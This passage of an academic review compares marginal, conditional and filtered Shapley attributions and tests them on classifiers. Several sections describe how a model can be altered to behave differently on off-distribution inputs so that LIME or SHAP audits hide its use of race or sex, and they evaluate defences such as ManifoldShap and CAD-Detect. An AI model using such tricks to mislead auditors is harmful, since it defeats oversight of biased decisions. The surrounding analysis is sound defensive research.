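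Taufiq and colleagues defend the weaker rule with a second model, $h$, which equals $f$ inside $\mathcal{Z}$ and returns 0 outside it. For model A, $h$ returns 1 only if both features are 1, so it uses $x_2$. Because $h$ matches $f$ on $\mathcal{Z}$, they argue that a score of zero for $x_2$ would be misleading.

The defence is reasonable for the running example, where any change to $x_2$ alone moves the input outside $\mathcal{Z}$, so realistic inputs can't show whether the model uses $x_2$. It is weaker when realistic inputs can show this. Take two independent standard normal features, the model $f(x)=x_1^2$, and a density cut-off that keeps 99% of the data. Varying $x_2$ inside this region with $x_1$ fixed shows that the output never changes. But ManifoldShap gives $x_2$ a score of about $-0.15$ at an input with $x_2=2.5$, compared with about 0.01 at $x_2=0$. Fixing $x_2$ at the unusual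 value of 2.5 makes the filter reject more values of $x_1$ far from zero, which lowers the average output from 0.95 to 0.66. The score comes from the filter alone, since marginal and conditional Shapley values both give $x_2$ zero here.

Symmetry requires two features with equal values to get equal scores if the model treats them alike. After filtering, the model has to treat them alike only on $\mathcal{Z}$, but $\mathcal{Z}$ and the data density must also be symmetric in the two features. A density cut-off gives a symmetric region if the density is symmetric, but a trained classifier may not, because it can learn slightly different rules for the two features.

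The condition on the density isn't specific to filtering. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) discuss the model $x_1+x_2$ with independent features that equal 1 or 2. If $x_1$ is 2 in 90% of rows and $x_2$ is 2 in 50%, then for the input $(2,2)$, $x_1$ gets a score of 0.1 and $x_2$ gets 0.5. They find this sensible because the value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output.

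After filtering, Model A meets all the conditions for symmetry because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are interchangeable on matching rows. Symmetry therefore requires the two features to have equal scores, which breaks the zero rule.

### Setting an input or learning its value

Janzing and colleagues regard marginal sampling as the right definition, not just a convenient approximation. They distinguish the features of a real person or object from the numbers entered into the program. A person's income may depend on education, but overwriting the income field doesn't change the education field. To find the effect of setting some inputs, one should therefore draw the others from their usual joint distribution, as the marginal value function does. This needs no assumptions about causes in the outside world, because the only causal link involved is from the program's inputs to its output.

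Janzing and colleagues' main example is model A with two features that always match, where the conditional method gives credit to $x_2$ even though the model ignores it. This doesn't contradict the theorem that Shapley values give zero to a player who contributes nothing, because the theorem is about the value function, and the conditional value function changes when $x_2$ joins. They object that users care about the model, which doesn't depend on $x_2$. They list the work of Aas, Jullum and Løland among the attempts to "improve" SHAP that they consider mistaken.

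Frye and colleagues answer that a model's formula can be misleading. If the other features determine a person's sex on all real data, replacing sex in the formula with a function of those features gives a model that never uses the sex field but makes the same predictions on that data. They therefore attribute the same bias to both models. Conditional values measure how much the information in a feature matters, whichever field the model gets it from. They also doubt that marginal values measure dependence on the formula well, because running a neural network on spliced rows isn't a controlled experiment.

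For an accurate model, conditional values approximately describe the data. If the model's output equals the true probability of the label, $v(S)$ is the probability of the label given the features in $S$. Frye and colleagues checked this on a survey of drug use, using a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added. These gains agreed with the conditional scores of the original forest.

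Unrealistic inputs aren't the only source of the dispute. Frye and colleagues suggest a case in which severely ill patients usually get intensive treatment, and the treatment slightly lowers mortality among equally ill patients. The numbers below are made up to fit this case.

| Illness | Treatment | Share of patients | Predicted mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| severe | intensive | 40% | 0.50 |
| severe | light | 10% | 0.60 |
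| mild | intensive | 10% | 0.05 |
| mild | light | 40% | 0.10 |

For a severely ill patient on intensive treatment, the marginal score for treatment is $-0.04$ and the conditional score is $+0.04$. The marginal score is negative because the model predicts lower mortality with more treatment. The conditional score is positive because learning that a patient gets intensive treatment suggests severe illness. All four combinations of severity and treatment are common, so a filter that keeps them would leave the marginal score unchanged. Better detectors can't settle which sign is right, because the two scores measure different things.

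Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that marginal values suit someone who wants to understand a particular model, while conditional values suit someone who uses a model to learn about the world. For the second case, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they also gave credit to ignored genes that were correlated with the selected ones.

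The researcher can also get this effect by changing the model. An elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, did about as well with marginal scores. It took seconds to fit, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional calculation.

Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper with Janzing, still hold that fixing a feature means setting it, but they evaluate the model only on realistic inputs. They object that conditional values give credit to a feature the model ignores, and their example has the same form as the running one. But the objection also applies to their own method, ManifoldShap, once its filter removes the mismatched rows.

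### Attributions from unmodified data

Li and Ting's rule for valid attributions would exclude most of these methods. They argue that using synthetic rows bases explanations on a distribution where the model's behaviour is irrelevant.

A filter doesn't satisfy this rule as written, because the rows it accepts are still splices. Importance weighting also uses splices, although its exact average can equal an average over real rows. Li and Ting accept Shapley values computed by retraining the classifier on every subset of features. But only one of those classifiers is the model in use, so most of the numbers in that calculation come from other models.

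The definition applies when the aim is to understand a model on the data it normally handles. Li and Ting concede that LIME and the usual sampling version of SHAP aim instead to understand the model across the whole input space, which they consider of limited practical use. That judgment is about what users need, and it doesn't refute the argument for marginal sampling.

In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) takes a more moderate position than Li and Ting, though not in reply to them. Gnasso uses conditional values but writes that they are not the only defensible choice, because marginal values estimate a different quantity. On this view, running the model on unrealistic inputs is a drawback if one wants to know which features carry information about the prediction in the data.

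### Debugging a model that may meet unusual inputs

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are heat sensors on a machine, and each model raises an alarm when it returns 1. The sensors nearly always agree. If the first one fails and reads 0 while the machine overheats, model B raises the alarm but model A does not. A developer needs to know this before installing either model. Marginal attributions of $(0.5,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.5)$ show which sensor each model relies on. Filtered attributions and DFAX would not show that model A depends on a single sensor, and conditional attributions barely show it.

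A model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data is irrelevant only if the model will never receive such inputs. That is a safe assumption for images spliced from several handwritten digits, but not for readings from sensors that can fail. When such inputs can occur, it also matters less that the model's outputs on them depend on the random seed. Those outputs are a poor guide to what the model learned from the training data, but the deployed model was trained with one particular seed and will return them.

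Marginal sampling is still a crude test. It makes the sensors disagree half the time and pairs readings at random, whereas real sensors may stick at zero or drift together. If the developer expects the sensors to disagree in 10% of cases, the formula with $m=0.10$ gives model A $(0.30,\,0.20)$. Importance sampling can use the expected operating conditions as its target distribution, provided the samples cover them. To test one particular fault, it is simpler to give the model readings with that fault and look at the output.

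A filter also doesn't have to throw its information away. With $a$ for the acceptance rate and $v_{\text{out}}$ for the average output on rejected inputs,

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=a\,v_{\mathcal Z}(S)+(1-a)\,v_{\text{out}}(S).$$

With $x_2$ fixed at 1, both models' outputs average 1 over the accepted inputs, while over the rejected inputs the average is 0 for A and 1 for B. Reporting both averages keeps the filtered explanation and shows what it leaves out, but it requires running the model on the rejected inputs too.

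Chen and colleagues suggest instead describing the input by independent factors. In the sensor example, these could be the first sensor's reading and whether the second sensor disagrees with it. Because the factors are independent, marginal and conditional values are equal, and drawing the factors separately reproduces the real frequencies of all four combinations. Model A then gets 0.5 for the reading and 0 for disagreement, and model B gets 0.49 and 0.01, so the scores still distinguish the models. But the choice of the first sensor as the reference is arbitrary, and choosing the second would swap the two models' scores. For most real data, nobody knows a set of independent factors.

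### Explaining a decision to the person affected

An applicant refused a loan may want to know what to change. If the bank uses model A and the explanation gives half the credit to $x_2$, the applicant may work on $x_2$ and be refused again. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for this purpose and tested them on a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by score, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

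This result is almost inevitable because, in a linear model, the marginal score of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average. This is exactly how much the output changes when one sets the feature to its average, and logistic regression is linear in the log odds. The test also changes one field at a time, which applicants often can't do. For example, paying off a loan may change the total debt, the number of open accounts and the monthly payments together. To give advice about such a change, one needs the causal version of $p_S$, and for that one has to know how the features affect one another.

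Conditional scores have another disadvantage for applicants, because they depend on which features the analyst lists. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index, which the model does not use, to the features being explained, it received credit and the other features' scores became relatively smaller. Filtering can have the same effect. In the running example, adding eight columns that always match the first two would cut the filtered score of $x_1$ from 0.25 to 0.05. A bank could make an embarrassing feature look minor by adding columns that its model ignores.

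For an applicant who suspects discrimination, marginal values can give false reassurance, as they did in Frye and colleagues' census experiment. A conditional score can reveal a model's hidden dependence on sex. Chen and colleagues mention using conditional scores this way even when the developers left the sensitive feature out of the model, though they add that a simple correlation analysis can also find the features that stand in for it.

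A nonzero conditional score doesn't prove discrimination either. If a model uses only working hours, conditional scores would still give sex some credit wherever men and women work different hours on average. Yeh and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether giving credit to a feature with no effect of its own is a strength or a flaw. The wording of an explanation matters to an applicant. "The model refused you because of $x_2$" is false for model A whichever method produced the score, but "applicants with your value of $x_2$ are usually refused" can be true.

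## Tests on models altered outside the data

For most trained models, nobody knows the correct attribution. An experimenter can avoid this problem by writing a model by hand so that its output on realistic inputs depends on one known feature. An explanation of the model's behaviour on real data should then rank that feature first. The experimenter then changes the model's output only on unrealistic inputs and checks whether the explanation changes too.

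The test also matters in practice because someone can make a model behave differently on unrealistic inputs so that its explanation misleads. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) counts this weakness among the most significant findings in its field.

### Two correlated features, only one of them used

In their main synthetic test, Taufiq and colleagues used two normally distributed features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a correlation of 0.85, and a model that returns $x_1$. The altered version adds $5x_2$ to the output outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. They explained 500 inputs with each value function and counted how often $x_2$ got the larger absolute score.

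| Value function | $x_2$ ranked first, unaltered model | $x_2$ ranked first, altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional (ManifoldShap without the filter) | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| RJBshap (output times density) | about 20% | more than ManifoldShap |
| Conditional | over 30% | more than ManifoldShap |

The first column can be checked by hand. For the unaltered model, every value function here except RJBshap gives

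$$\phi_1=x_1-\tfrac12v(\{2\}),\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12v(\{2\}),$$

so $x_2$ ranks first exactly when $x_1$ lies between 0 and $v(\{2\})$. The interventional value of $v(\{2\})$ is 0, so this never happens. The conditional value is $0.85\,x_2$, and for normal data the share of inputs that meet the condition is $\arcsin(0.85)/\pi\approx32\%$. With the exact 99.9% region, ManifoldShap's $v(\{2\})$ is about 0.26 at $x_2=1$, and integrating over the data gives roughly 6% wrong rankings, not far from the 4% in the experiment. These errors therefore come from the definitions, and better estimates would not remove them.

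They count as errors because Taufiq and colleagues treat the unaltered model's interventional scores as the truth. Someone interested in the information that $x_2$ carries would not use those scores as the standard.

ManifoldShap's increase from 4% to 10% is puzzling. If the filter and the alteration use the same region, the original and altered models give the same output for every input the filter accepts, so the scores should not change. Taufiq and colleagues don't explain the increase, but they estimate the region with a VAE. A VAE's density bound usually involves random draws, so an input near the region's edge might count as inside on one run and outside on the next.

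They also describe the two models as impossible to tell apart on the data because both have a test error of 0. That depends on the size of the test set. One real row in 1,000 lies outside the region, where the added term has a typical size of 14 when the exact region is used. The expected mean squared error is then about 0.2, which is large for an output with a variance of 1. A sample of 500 rows has a 61% chance of containing no such row, but a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, and errors of that size would be easy to detect.

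A second test uses a classifier that returns 1 when $x_1>0.5$, with a correlation of 0.90. The altered version responds to $x_1$ in the opposite direction outside the region but keeps an accuracy of at least 99.5% on test data. The rule does not use $x_2$, but $x_2$ helps determine whether an input lies outside the region, so it affects the altered version's output. After the alteration, the interventional scores had the largest errors. ManifoldShap's errors stayed mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, on a scale where the absolute scores of the two features add up to 1. It also ranked $x_2$ first less often than the other methods. With conditional values, $x_2$ ranked first for about a quarter of inputs even before the alteration.

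### Sparse regions, many features and poor density estimates

At a correlation of 0.99, ManifoldShap's scores look much like the conditional ones and lose their advantage over them. By the formula above, conditional values would then rank the wrong feature first for 45% of inputs, even in an unaltered model, so a filter that produces similar scores can't do much better.

The number of features mattered less. Taufiq and colleagues tested 100, 200 and 500 equally correlated features with a model that returns $x_1$ on the region and adds $10x_2$ outside it. Interventional values ranked $x_2$ first for more than 90% of inputs. ManifoldShap ranked $x_1$ first for more than 80% at every size, while conditional values and RJBshap did so for less than half. The conditional results got worse as features were added, which Taufiq and colleagues attribute to more features sharing the credit. However,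 features that all follow one common factor are a favourable case for a filter.

Density errors also made little difference. In the version with 50 features, the mean squared error of the density estimate fell from 395 after 10 rounds of training to 64 after 200, while ManifoldShap's share of correct rankings stayed close to 80%. But it is unclear from the description whether the model was altered in the same region each time while the filter's region changed. If each new estimate set both regions, a poor estimate would do little harm, because the filter would still remove exactly the inputs on which the model had been altered.

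### Court records and crime statistics

On real data, Taufiq and colleagues used the COMPAS and Communities and Crime datasets and added two columns to each. Each column copies the dataset's sensitive feature 90% of the time and is zero otherwise. A classifier trained on real and perturbed rows determines the region. Inside the region, the COMPAS model depends only on whether a defendant is African American, and the Communities and Crime model depends only on the white share of the population. Outside it, both models depend on the added columns instead.

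They explained 500 held-out rows from each dataset. With interventional values, conditional values and RJBshap, an added column ranked first more often than the sensitive feature. With ManifoldShap, the sensitive feature ranked first for most rows, and an added column never did. Unlike interventional values, conditional values failed because of the correlation, which leads them to give credit to the added columns whatever the model does outside the region.

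ManifoldShap gave the added columns a score of exactly 0, which is suspiciously good. In the COMPAS data, an added column is never 1 for a defendant who isn't African American, so a perfect detector would reject that combination. With the column held at 1, every accepted input would describe an African American defendant, and the coalition's value would rise to 1. If half of the defendants are African American and we consider only these two features, each gets 0.25, as in the running example. A score of 0 therefore suggests that the detector accepted combinations that never occur or ignored the added columns. A better detector would have brought ManifoldShap's scores closer to the conditional ones.

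### When the filter and the alteration share a region

The real-data test has a more basic weakness, because the same region determines both where the model is altered and which inputs ManifoldShap uses to explain it. The altered model is identical to the original on every input the filter accepts, so the exact scores are identical too. This would be true even if the region were chosen at random and had nothing to do with the data.

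The experiment illustrates ManifoldShap's robustness guarantee, but it can't show how well the method works when an auditor has to estimate the region independently.

A small mismatch can reverse the result. Suppose the first synthetic model has the input $(1,1)$, with replacements drawn from each feature's own distribution, and the alteration and the filter use exact highest-density regions of different sizes.

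| Model unaltered on | Filter keeps | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of the data | 99.9% of the data | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 99.9% of the data | 99% of the data | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 99% of the data | 99.9% of the data | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A filter that is stricter than necessary excludes every altered input but moves the scores towards the conditional ones. With a filter that is too lenient, 13% of the accepted inputs come from the altered part when one feature is held at 1, and $x_2$ scores twice as high as $x_1$. The two accepted regions differ by less than 1% of the real data. The effect is large partly because the alteration is large. For outputs between 0 and 1, a coalition's value can change by at most the share of accepted inputs on which the model has changed.

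After filtering, the share of inputs on which the model's behavior was altered can be much higher than the detector's error rate. Suppose the behavior was altered on 800 of 1,000 perturbed inputs, and a separate detector rejects 90% of those 800 while accepting all of the other 200. The 80 that remain make up 29% of the 280 inputs in the average.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends constraining queries to the data manifold to counter manipulated explanations. These examples show how much this remedy depends on where the auditor draws the manifold's boundary.

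### Separate detectors for the model and the auditor

In Carmichael and Scheirer's test, the model and the auditor use different detectors. A random forest determines when the model switches behavior, while the auditor uses KNN-CAD, which compares the model's output on an input with its outputs on nearby real rows. The auditor's reference rows come from the test data, which was not used to train the forest. On rows that the forest classifies as real, the models use race for COMPAS, gender for German credit and the white share of the population for Communities and Crime. On other rows, they use one or two harmless features.

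CAD-Detect tests whether a model has been altered. It computes KNN-CAD scores for real and perturbed rows, plots the cumulative distribution of each, and subtracts the area under the real curve from the area under the perturbed one. For scores between 0 and 1, this equals the average score of the real rows minus that of the perturbed rows. A result of 0.30 means the model's outputs look much less normal on perturbed rows than on real ones. Where the table below gives two numbers, the first is for one harmless feature and the second is for two.

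| Dataset | Explanation method | Unaltered model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German credit | LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| German credit | SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

With SHAP, any cut-off between 0.00 and 0.12 separates all the altered models from the unaltered ones. With LIME, the cut-off has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. The results varied over ten trials with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so another run could easily leave no LIME cut-off that separates the models. Carmichael and Scheirer knew all the results when they gave these ranges, whereas an auditor with a new dataset has to choose a cut-off without an unaltered model for comparison.

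They attribute SHAP's advantage to its more realistic perturbations. Even an unaltered model's outputs look abnormal on LIME's perturbed inputs, which raises the unaltered model's scores and narrows the gap between them and the altered models' scores. On Communities and Crime, this gap was generally about five times as large with SHAP as with LIME. SHAP's advantage was smaller on COMPAS and German credit. The gap was widest when KNN-CAD used few neighbours, and using more than 1,000 perturbed inputs made the results little more consistent.

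CAD-Defend tries to repair the explanation itself by discarding samples with low KNN-CAD scores and refilling the batch. Carmichael and Scheirer measured its success by the rank correlation between the explanation and the features that the model uses on real data.

| Dataset | Explanation method | Unaltered, no defence | Altered, no defence | Altered, CAD-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.31 | 0.23, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.31 |
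| COMPAS | SHAP | 0.29 | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.28, 0.26 |
| German credit | LIME | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| German credit | SHAP | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.21 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.20, 0.31 |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 0.08 | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.30 |

The scores are low even for unaltered models, partly because the target treats all unused features as tied, while an explanation must rank them. The useful comparison is therefore between columns. CAD-Defend raised the score in every case, usually to about the level of the unaltered model. SHAP has no clear advantage here, so the claim that it is easier to defend depends mainly on the detection results.

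The results on Communities and Crime are the least convincing. With SHAP, altering the model lowered the correlation by only 0.01, so the correlation barely reflects the problem the defence is supposed to solve. With the defence, the correlation reached 0.31, well above that of an unaltered model without it, so CAD-Defend did more than restore the original explanation. It also changed the explanations of unaltered models, lowering the correlation from 0.21 to 0.16 with LIME and raising it from 0.08 to 0.20 with SHAP.

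Plots of the three most important features show one partial failure of CAD-Defend. On Communities and Crime, with LIME and one harmless feature, it moved the sensitive feature into second place more often, but not into first. CAD-Detect still flagged that model, but only narrowly, at 0.12 against 0.09.

Carmichael and Scheirer also report the mean squared difference between the defended explanation and the one LIME or SHAP gives for the unaltered model. It never exceeded 0.05 and was mostly 0.00 or 0.01. Averaging over features can hide a serious error. If one score out of 100 is wrong by 0.5, the mean squared difference is 0.0025, which rounds to 0.00.

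These results are stronger evidence than ManifoldShap's real-data test because the detectors are separate, even though the improvements are smaller. But the models are still simple, since a single feature determines every decision on rows that the forest accepts. A model that combines many features has a more complicated decision boundary, which makes KNN-CAD less reliable. Carmichael and Scheirer also leave out models that mislead only occasionally, which they expect to be harder to detect.

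### More realistic samples and combined explanations

An explainer can also avoid altered behaviour by generating more realistic samples. Carmichael and Scheirer credit Neighbourhood SHAP and EMaP with some protection of this kind. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, replace the perturbations in LIME and SHAP with samples from generators that learn the training distribution. In their example, the price of a large house is hidden, and SHAP fills in prices from the whole dataset, including many that are far too low for such a house. Two of their three generators can produce rows similar to the explained one, so most of the replacement prices come from other large houses.

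Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja deliberately made their test hard on the defence. They prepared the altered models with the same improved generators that the explainer uses, so the models had already been exposed to samples of that kind. In ManifoldShap's test, by contrast, sharing a detector guaranteed that the defence would succeed. They counted how often an explanation failed to show the sensitive feature as important, and report that better sampling made LIME and SHAP more robust. IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by substituting existing feature values, was the most robust.

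How badly an explanation fails depends on how well the altered model recognises perturbed inputs. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) varied this in a replication on COMPAS, measuring recognition by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. LIME's explanations failed abruptly at an F1 of about 0.75, while SHAP's began to fail at about 0.5 and worsened gradually. This agrees with the difference between the two methods in Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, where forests recognised LIME's rows almost perfectly and SHAP's much less reliably. LIME's higher threshold offers little protection if it is easy to train detectors that exceed it.

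Chauhan and colleagues suggest multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The product's accuracy, by their measure, stayed above 0.8 until an F1 of about 0.75, then declined more slowly than LIME's. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because they altered the models with LIME or SHAP in mind, not the product. They also haven't compared the product with LIME and SHAP for explaining ordinary models.

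Multiplying the scores creates other problems. A feature with scores of −0.4 and −0.3 gets +0.12, so evidence against a decision becomes evidence for it. A reliable method also doesn't make up for one that gives misleading scores. If LIME gives race 0.5 and a harmless column 0, while SHAP gives race 0 and the column 0.5, both products are 0.

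## Tests on models whose true attributions are unknown

The true attributions are known for a hand-written model but not for a network trained on photographs, so researchers who test attributions on such a network need a substitute. They remove the highest-scoring features and record how the output changes, compare the attribution map with a box around the object, ask people which map looks better, or remove features and retrain the network. Several of these tests run the network on the same kind of unrealistic inputs that filtering and reweighting are meant to address.

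### Deletion and the inputs it creates

The most common substitute is Deletion. It removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and averages the model's output for the explained class along the way:

$$\text{Deletion}=\int_0^1 f(P_\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the image without the top-scoring fraction $\theta$ of its pixels. If the map ranks the pixels that matter highest, the output drops early and the score is low. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

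In the running example, suppose removing a feature sets it to 0, and we want to explain the input $(1,1)$. Model A, which returns $x_1$, outputs 1, 0, 0 if we remove $x_1$ first and 1, 1, 0 if we remove $x_2$ first. If we join the points with straight lines, the areas under the curves are 0.25 and 0.75, so Deletion correctly gives the better score to the map that ranks $x_1$ first. But both curves start and end at the same inputs, so the whole difference comes from the middle step, where the model runs on $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$. Model B gives the opposite result on those two inputs. Deletion also uses only the order of the attribution scores, so it scores $(0.5,\,0)$ and $(0.26,\,0.24)$ the same.

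Removing a pixel from a photograph usually means painting it black or grey, which can add evidence. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, give the example of a classifier that separates black cats from white ones. Blackening the cat's fur doesn't remove the evidence for a black cat and may strengthen it. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they also tested how well an out-of-distribution detector could tell the images that insertion and deletion tests produce from ordinary photographs. Its AUROC was 0.90 with a ResNet-50 and 0.88 with a vision transformer, where 0.5 is chance.

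The curves are often irregular. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 if the output falls at every step and near 0 if it has no trend. Zhu and colleagues found a $\tau$ of 0.22 on the ResNet-50 for Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the model's gradients along a path from a blank image to the original. A bad ranking of the pixels can also make a curve irregular, so this number doesn't isolate the effect of unrealistic inputs.

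Problems also arise when the explained image is itself unfamiliar. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, tested methods that explain a prediction by selecting image regions. On photographs from outside the training distribution, the insertion and deletion scores worsened by up to 40%, and they conclude that the explanations were worse. They may be right, but the insertion score also depends on the model's output for the complete image, where the insertion curve ends. If that output falls from 0.90 to 0.54 and the curve keeps its shape, the insertion score falls by 40% even though the ranking is equally good.

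### RISE+, OCCLUSION+ and LIME+ in 2021

Qiu and colleagues recognised the problem with Deletion and corrected it the same way they had corrected the attribution methods. Deletion+ multiplies the output at every step by the inlier score $s$:

$$\text{Deletion}^{+}=\int_0^1 f(P_\theta)\,s(P_\theta)\,d\theta$$

They tested RISE+ and OCCLUSION+ by explaining two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a VGG16, on groups of 500 photographs from ImageNet and Pascal VOC. Besides the two deletion scores, they used two measures of localisation. The Pointing Game is the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel lies inside the box around the object. WIoSR is the share of the map's brightness that lies inside the box, averaged over brightness cut-offs. Lower deletion scores and higher localisation scores are better. Each table cell gives the original method's result, then the result with inlier scores.

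| Method | Images | Classifier | Deletion | Deletion+ | Pointing Game | WIoSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.116 → 0.113 | 0.075 → 0.070 | 0.958 → 0.970 | 0.811 → 0.831 |
| RISE | ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.113 → 0.112 | 0.073 → 0.069 | 0.978 → 0.981 | 0.828 → 0.844 |
| RISE | VOC | ResNet-50 | 0.187 → 0.212 | 0.120 → 0.083 | 0.876 → 0.888 | 0.657 → 0.674 |
| RISE | VOC | VGG16 | 0.106 → 0.136 | 0.072 → 0.059 | 0.953 → 0.940 | 0.726 → 0.724 |
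| Occlusion | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.179 → 0.152 | 0.111 → 0.084 | 0.933 → 0.950 | 0.812 → 0.811 |
| Occlusion | ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.125 → 0.134 | 0.080 → 0.075 | 0.935 → 0.947 | 0.824 → 0.814 |
| Occlusion | VOC | ResNet-50 | 0.183 → 0.251 | 0.113 → 0.104 | 0.855 → 0.807 | 0.702 → 0.622 |
| Occlusion | VOC | VGG16 | 0.098 → 0.159 | 0.348 → 0.346 | 0.881 → 0.841 | 0.755 → 0.727 |

Plain Deletion improved in three of the eight comparisons and got worse in five, while Deletion+ improved in all eight. On ImageNet, the changes in Deletion for RISE+ were no larger than the variation between groups of images. Deletion worsened much more on VOC, where OCCLUSION+ raised it by 37% for one classifier and 62% for the other, and also localised objects less well.

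The last row contains an error. An inlier score never exceeds 1, so Deletion+ can't be higher than Deletion on the same images, but the table lists 0.348 for Deletion+ against 0.098 for Deletion. The reported spread for that entry is 0.397, which suggests that something went wrong in one of the runs. I would not count the "improvement" of 0.002 as evidence.

### Grading a method with its own detector

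For the ResNet-50 on VOC, RISE+ has a better Deletion+ score than RISE but a worse Deletion score. Dividing Deletion+ by Deletion gives the average inlier score along the deletion path, weighted by the model's output. This average is $0.120/0.187\approx0.64$ with RISE's order and $0.083/0.212\approx0.39$ with RISE+'s order. Deleting pixels in RISE+'s order therefore lowered the detector's score faster and the classifier's output more slowly. Had the average stayed at 0.64, Deletion+ would have risen from 0.120 to 0.136, so the entire improvement comes from the detector.

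This is expected, because Qiu and colleagues used the same kind of inlier score to make the maps and to grade them. For example, if a model returns 0.9 for every image, no pixel matters to it, and Deletion is 0.9 for any pixel order. RISE+'s formula implies that its map for this model is a map of inlier scores, so it will tend to rank first the pixels whose removal lowers the detector's score. If the average inlier score along the path is 0.6 for a random order and 0.4 for RISE+'s order, Deletion+ falls by a third, from 0.54 to 0.36, so RISE+'s map appears to explain the model better even though the model ignores its input.

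Using a different detector for grading would only partly help, because two detectors trained on the same photographs are likely to respond to the same objects. Even an independent detector would change what the test measures. Suppose the mismatched rows in the running example get an inlier score of 0.06 and the explained input gets 1. Deletion+ for model A is then 0.25 if we remove $x_1$ first and 0.28 if we remove $x_2$ first, compared with 0.25 and 0.75 for plain Deletion. Deletion+ barely distinguishes the right order from the wrong one, because the evidence for the right order is in the rows it discounts.

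### Maps that find the object

The localisation measures don't use the detector, which makes them a more independent check, but they test whether the map finds the object, which may not be what the classifier relies on. For example, a classifier may recognise a boat by the water around it, and a map that correctly highlights the water would miss the box. WIoSR also ignores how much of the object the map covers, so a map whose only bright pixel is inside the box gets a perfect score.

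In 2021, Qiu and colleagues reported what they call the degradation case, in which RISE returns nearly the same map whatever the photograph shows. They counted an image as degraded if its map had a correlation above 0.8 with the average of all the masks, and found this for 7.4% of images.

| Images | Classifier | Deletion | Deletion+ | Pointing Game | WIoSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.411 → 0.354 | 0.256 → 0.192 | 0.794 → 0.952 | 0.755 → 0.883 |
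| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.398 → 0.372 | 0.260 → 0.219 | 0.897 → 1.000 | 0.785 → 0.881 |
| VOC | ResNet-50 | 0.564 → 0.504 | 0.356 → 0.147 | 0.527 → 0.926 | 0.562 → 0.806 |
| VOC | VGG16 | 0.505 → 0.528 | 0.494 → 0.151 | 0.720 → 1.000 | 0.606 → 0.868 |

If the rate is the same for both collections, a group of 500 contains about 37 such images. On VOC with the ResNet-50, the brightest pixel then falls inside the box for about 34 of them instead of 20. Plain Deletion also improved in three of the four rows, and that result does not depend on using the detector for evaluation.

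But the gain can come from the detector in another way. The RISE+ maps for these images are mostly maps of inlier scores, and a detector trained to recognise the 20 VOC classes will usually respond to an object from one of them. Scoring maps made from the inlier scores alone would be an easy way to check how much of the gain this explains, but the published comparisons don't include such maps.

They also leave out a simpler fix that needs no detector. The repeated map appears because a finite set of random masks covers some pixels more often than others, and RISE adds up the outputs without correcting for this. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of masks that leave it visible (or by the sum of the mask values there) gives a flat map when the model's output is constant and shows any small differences that remain when it isn't.

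Qiu and colleagues give an object that nearly fills the frame as one example of how degradation arises. There must be other causes on VOC, because any pixel would hit the box if the object filled the frame, yet RISE's brightest pixel missed the box in almost half of these images with the ResNet-50. In some of them, the classifier may have kept its output because it relied on the background or on several redundant cues. For such an image, a map that strongly highlights the object scores better than RISE's map but may be equally wrong about what the classifier used.

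### Asking people which map is better

Qiu and colleagues considered the computed measures inapplicable to LIME because it gives positive and negative weights to patches, so their evidence for LIME+ consists of example images and a user study. However, one can delete patches in order of weight as easily as pixels.

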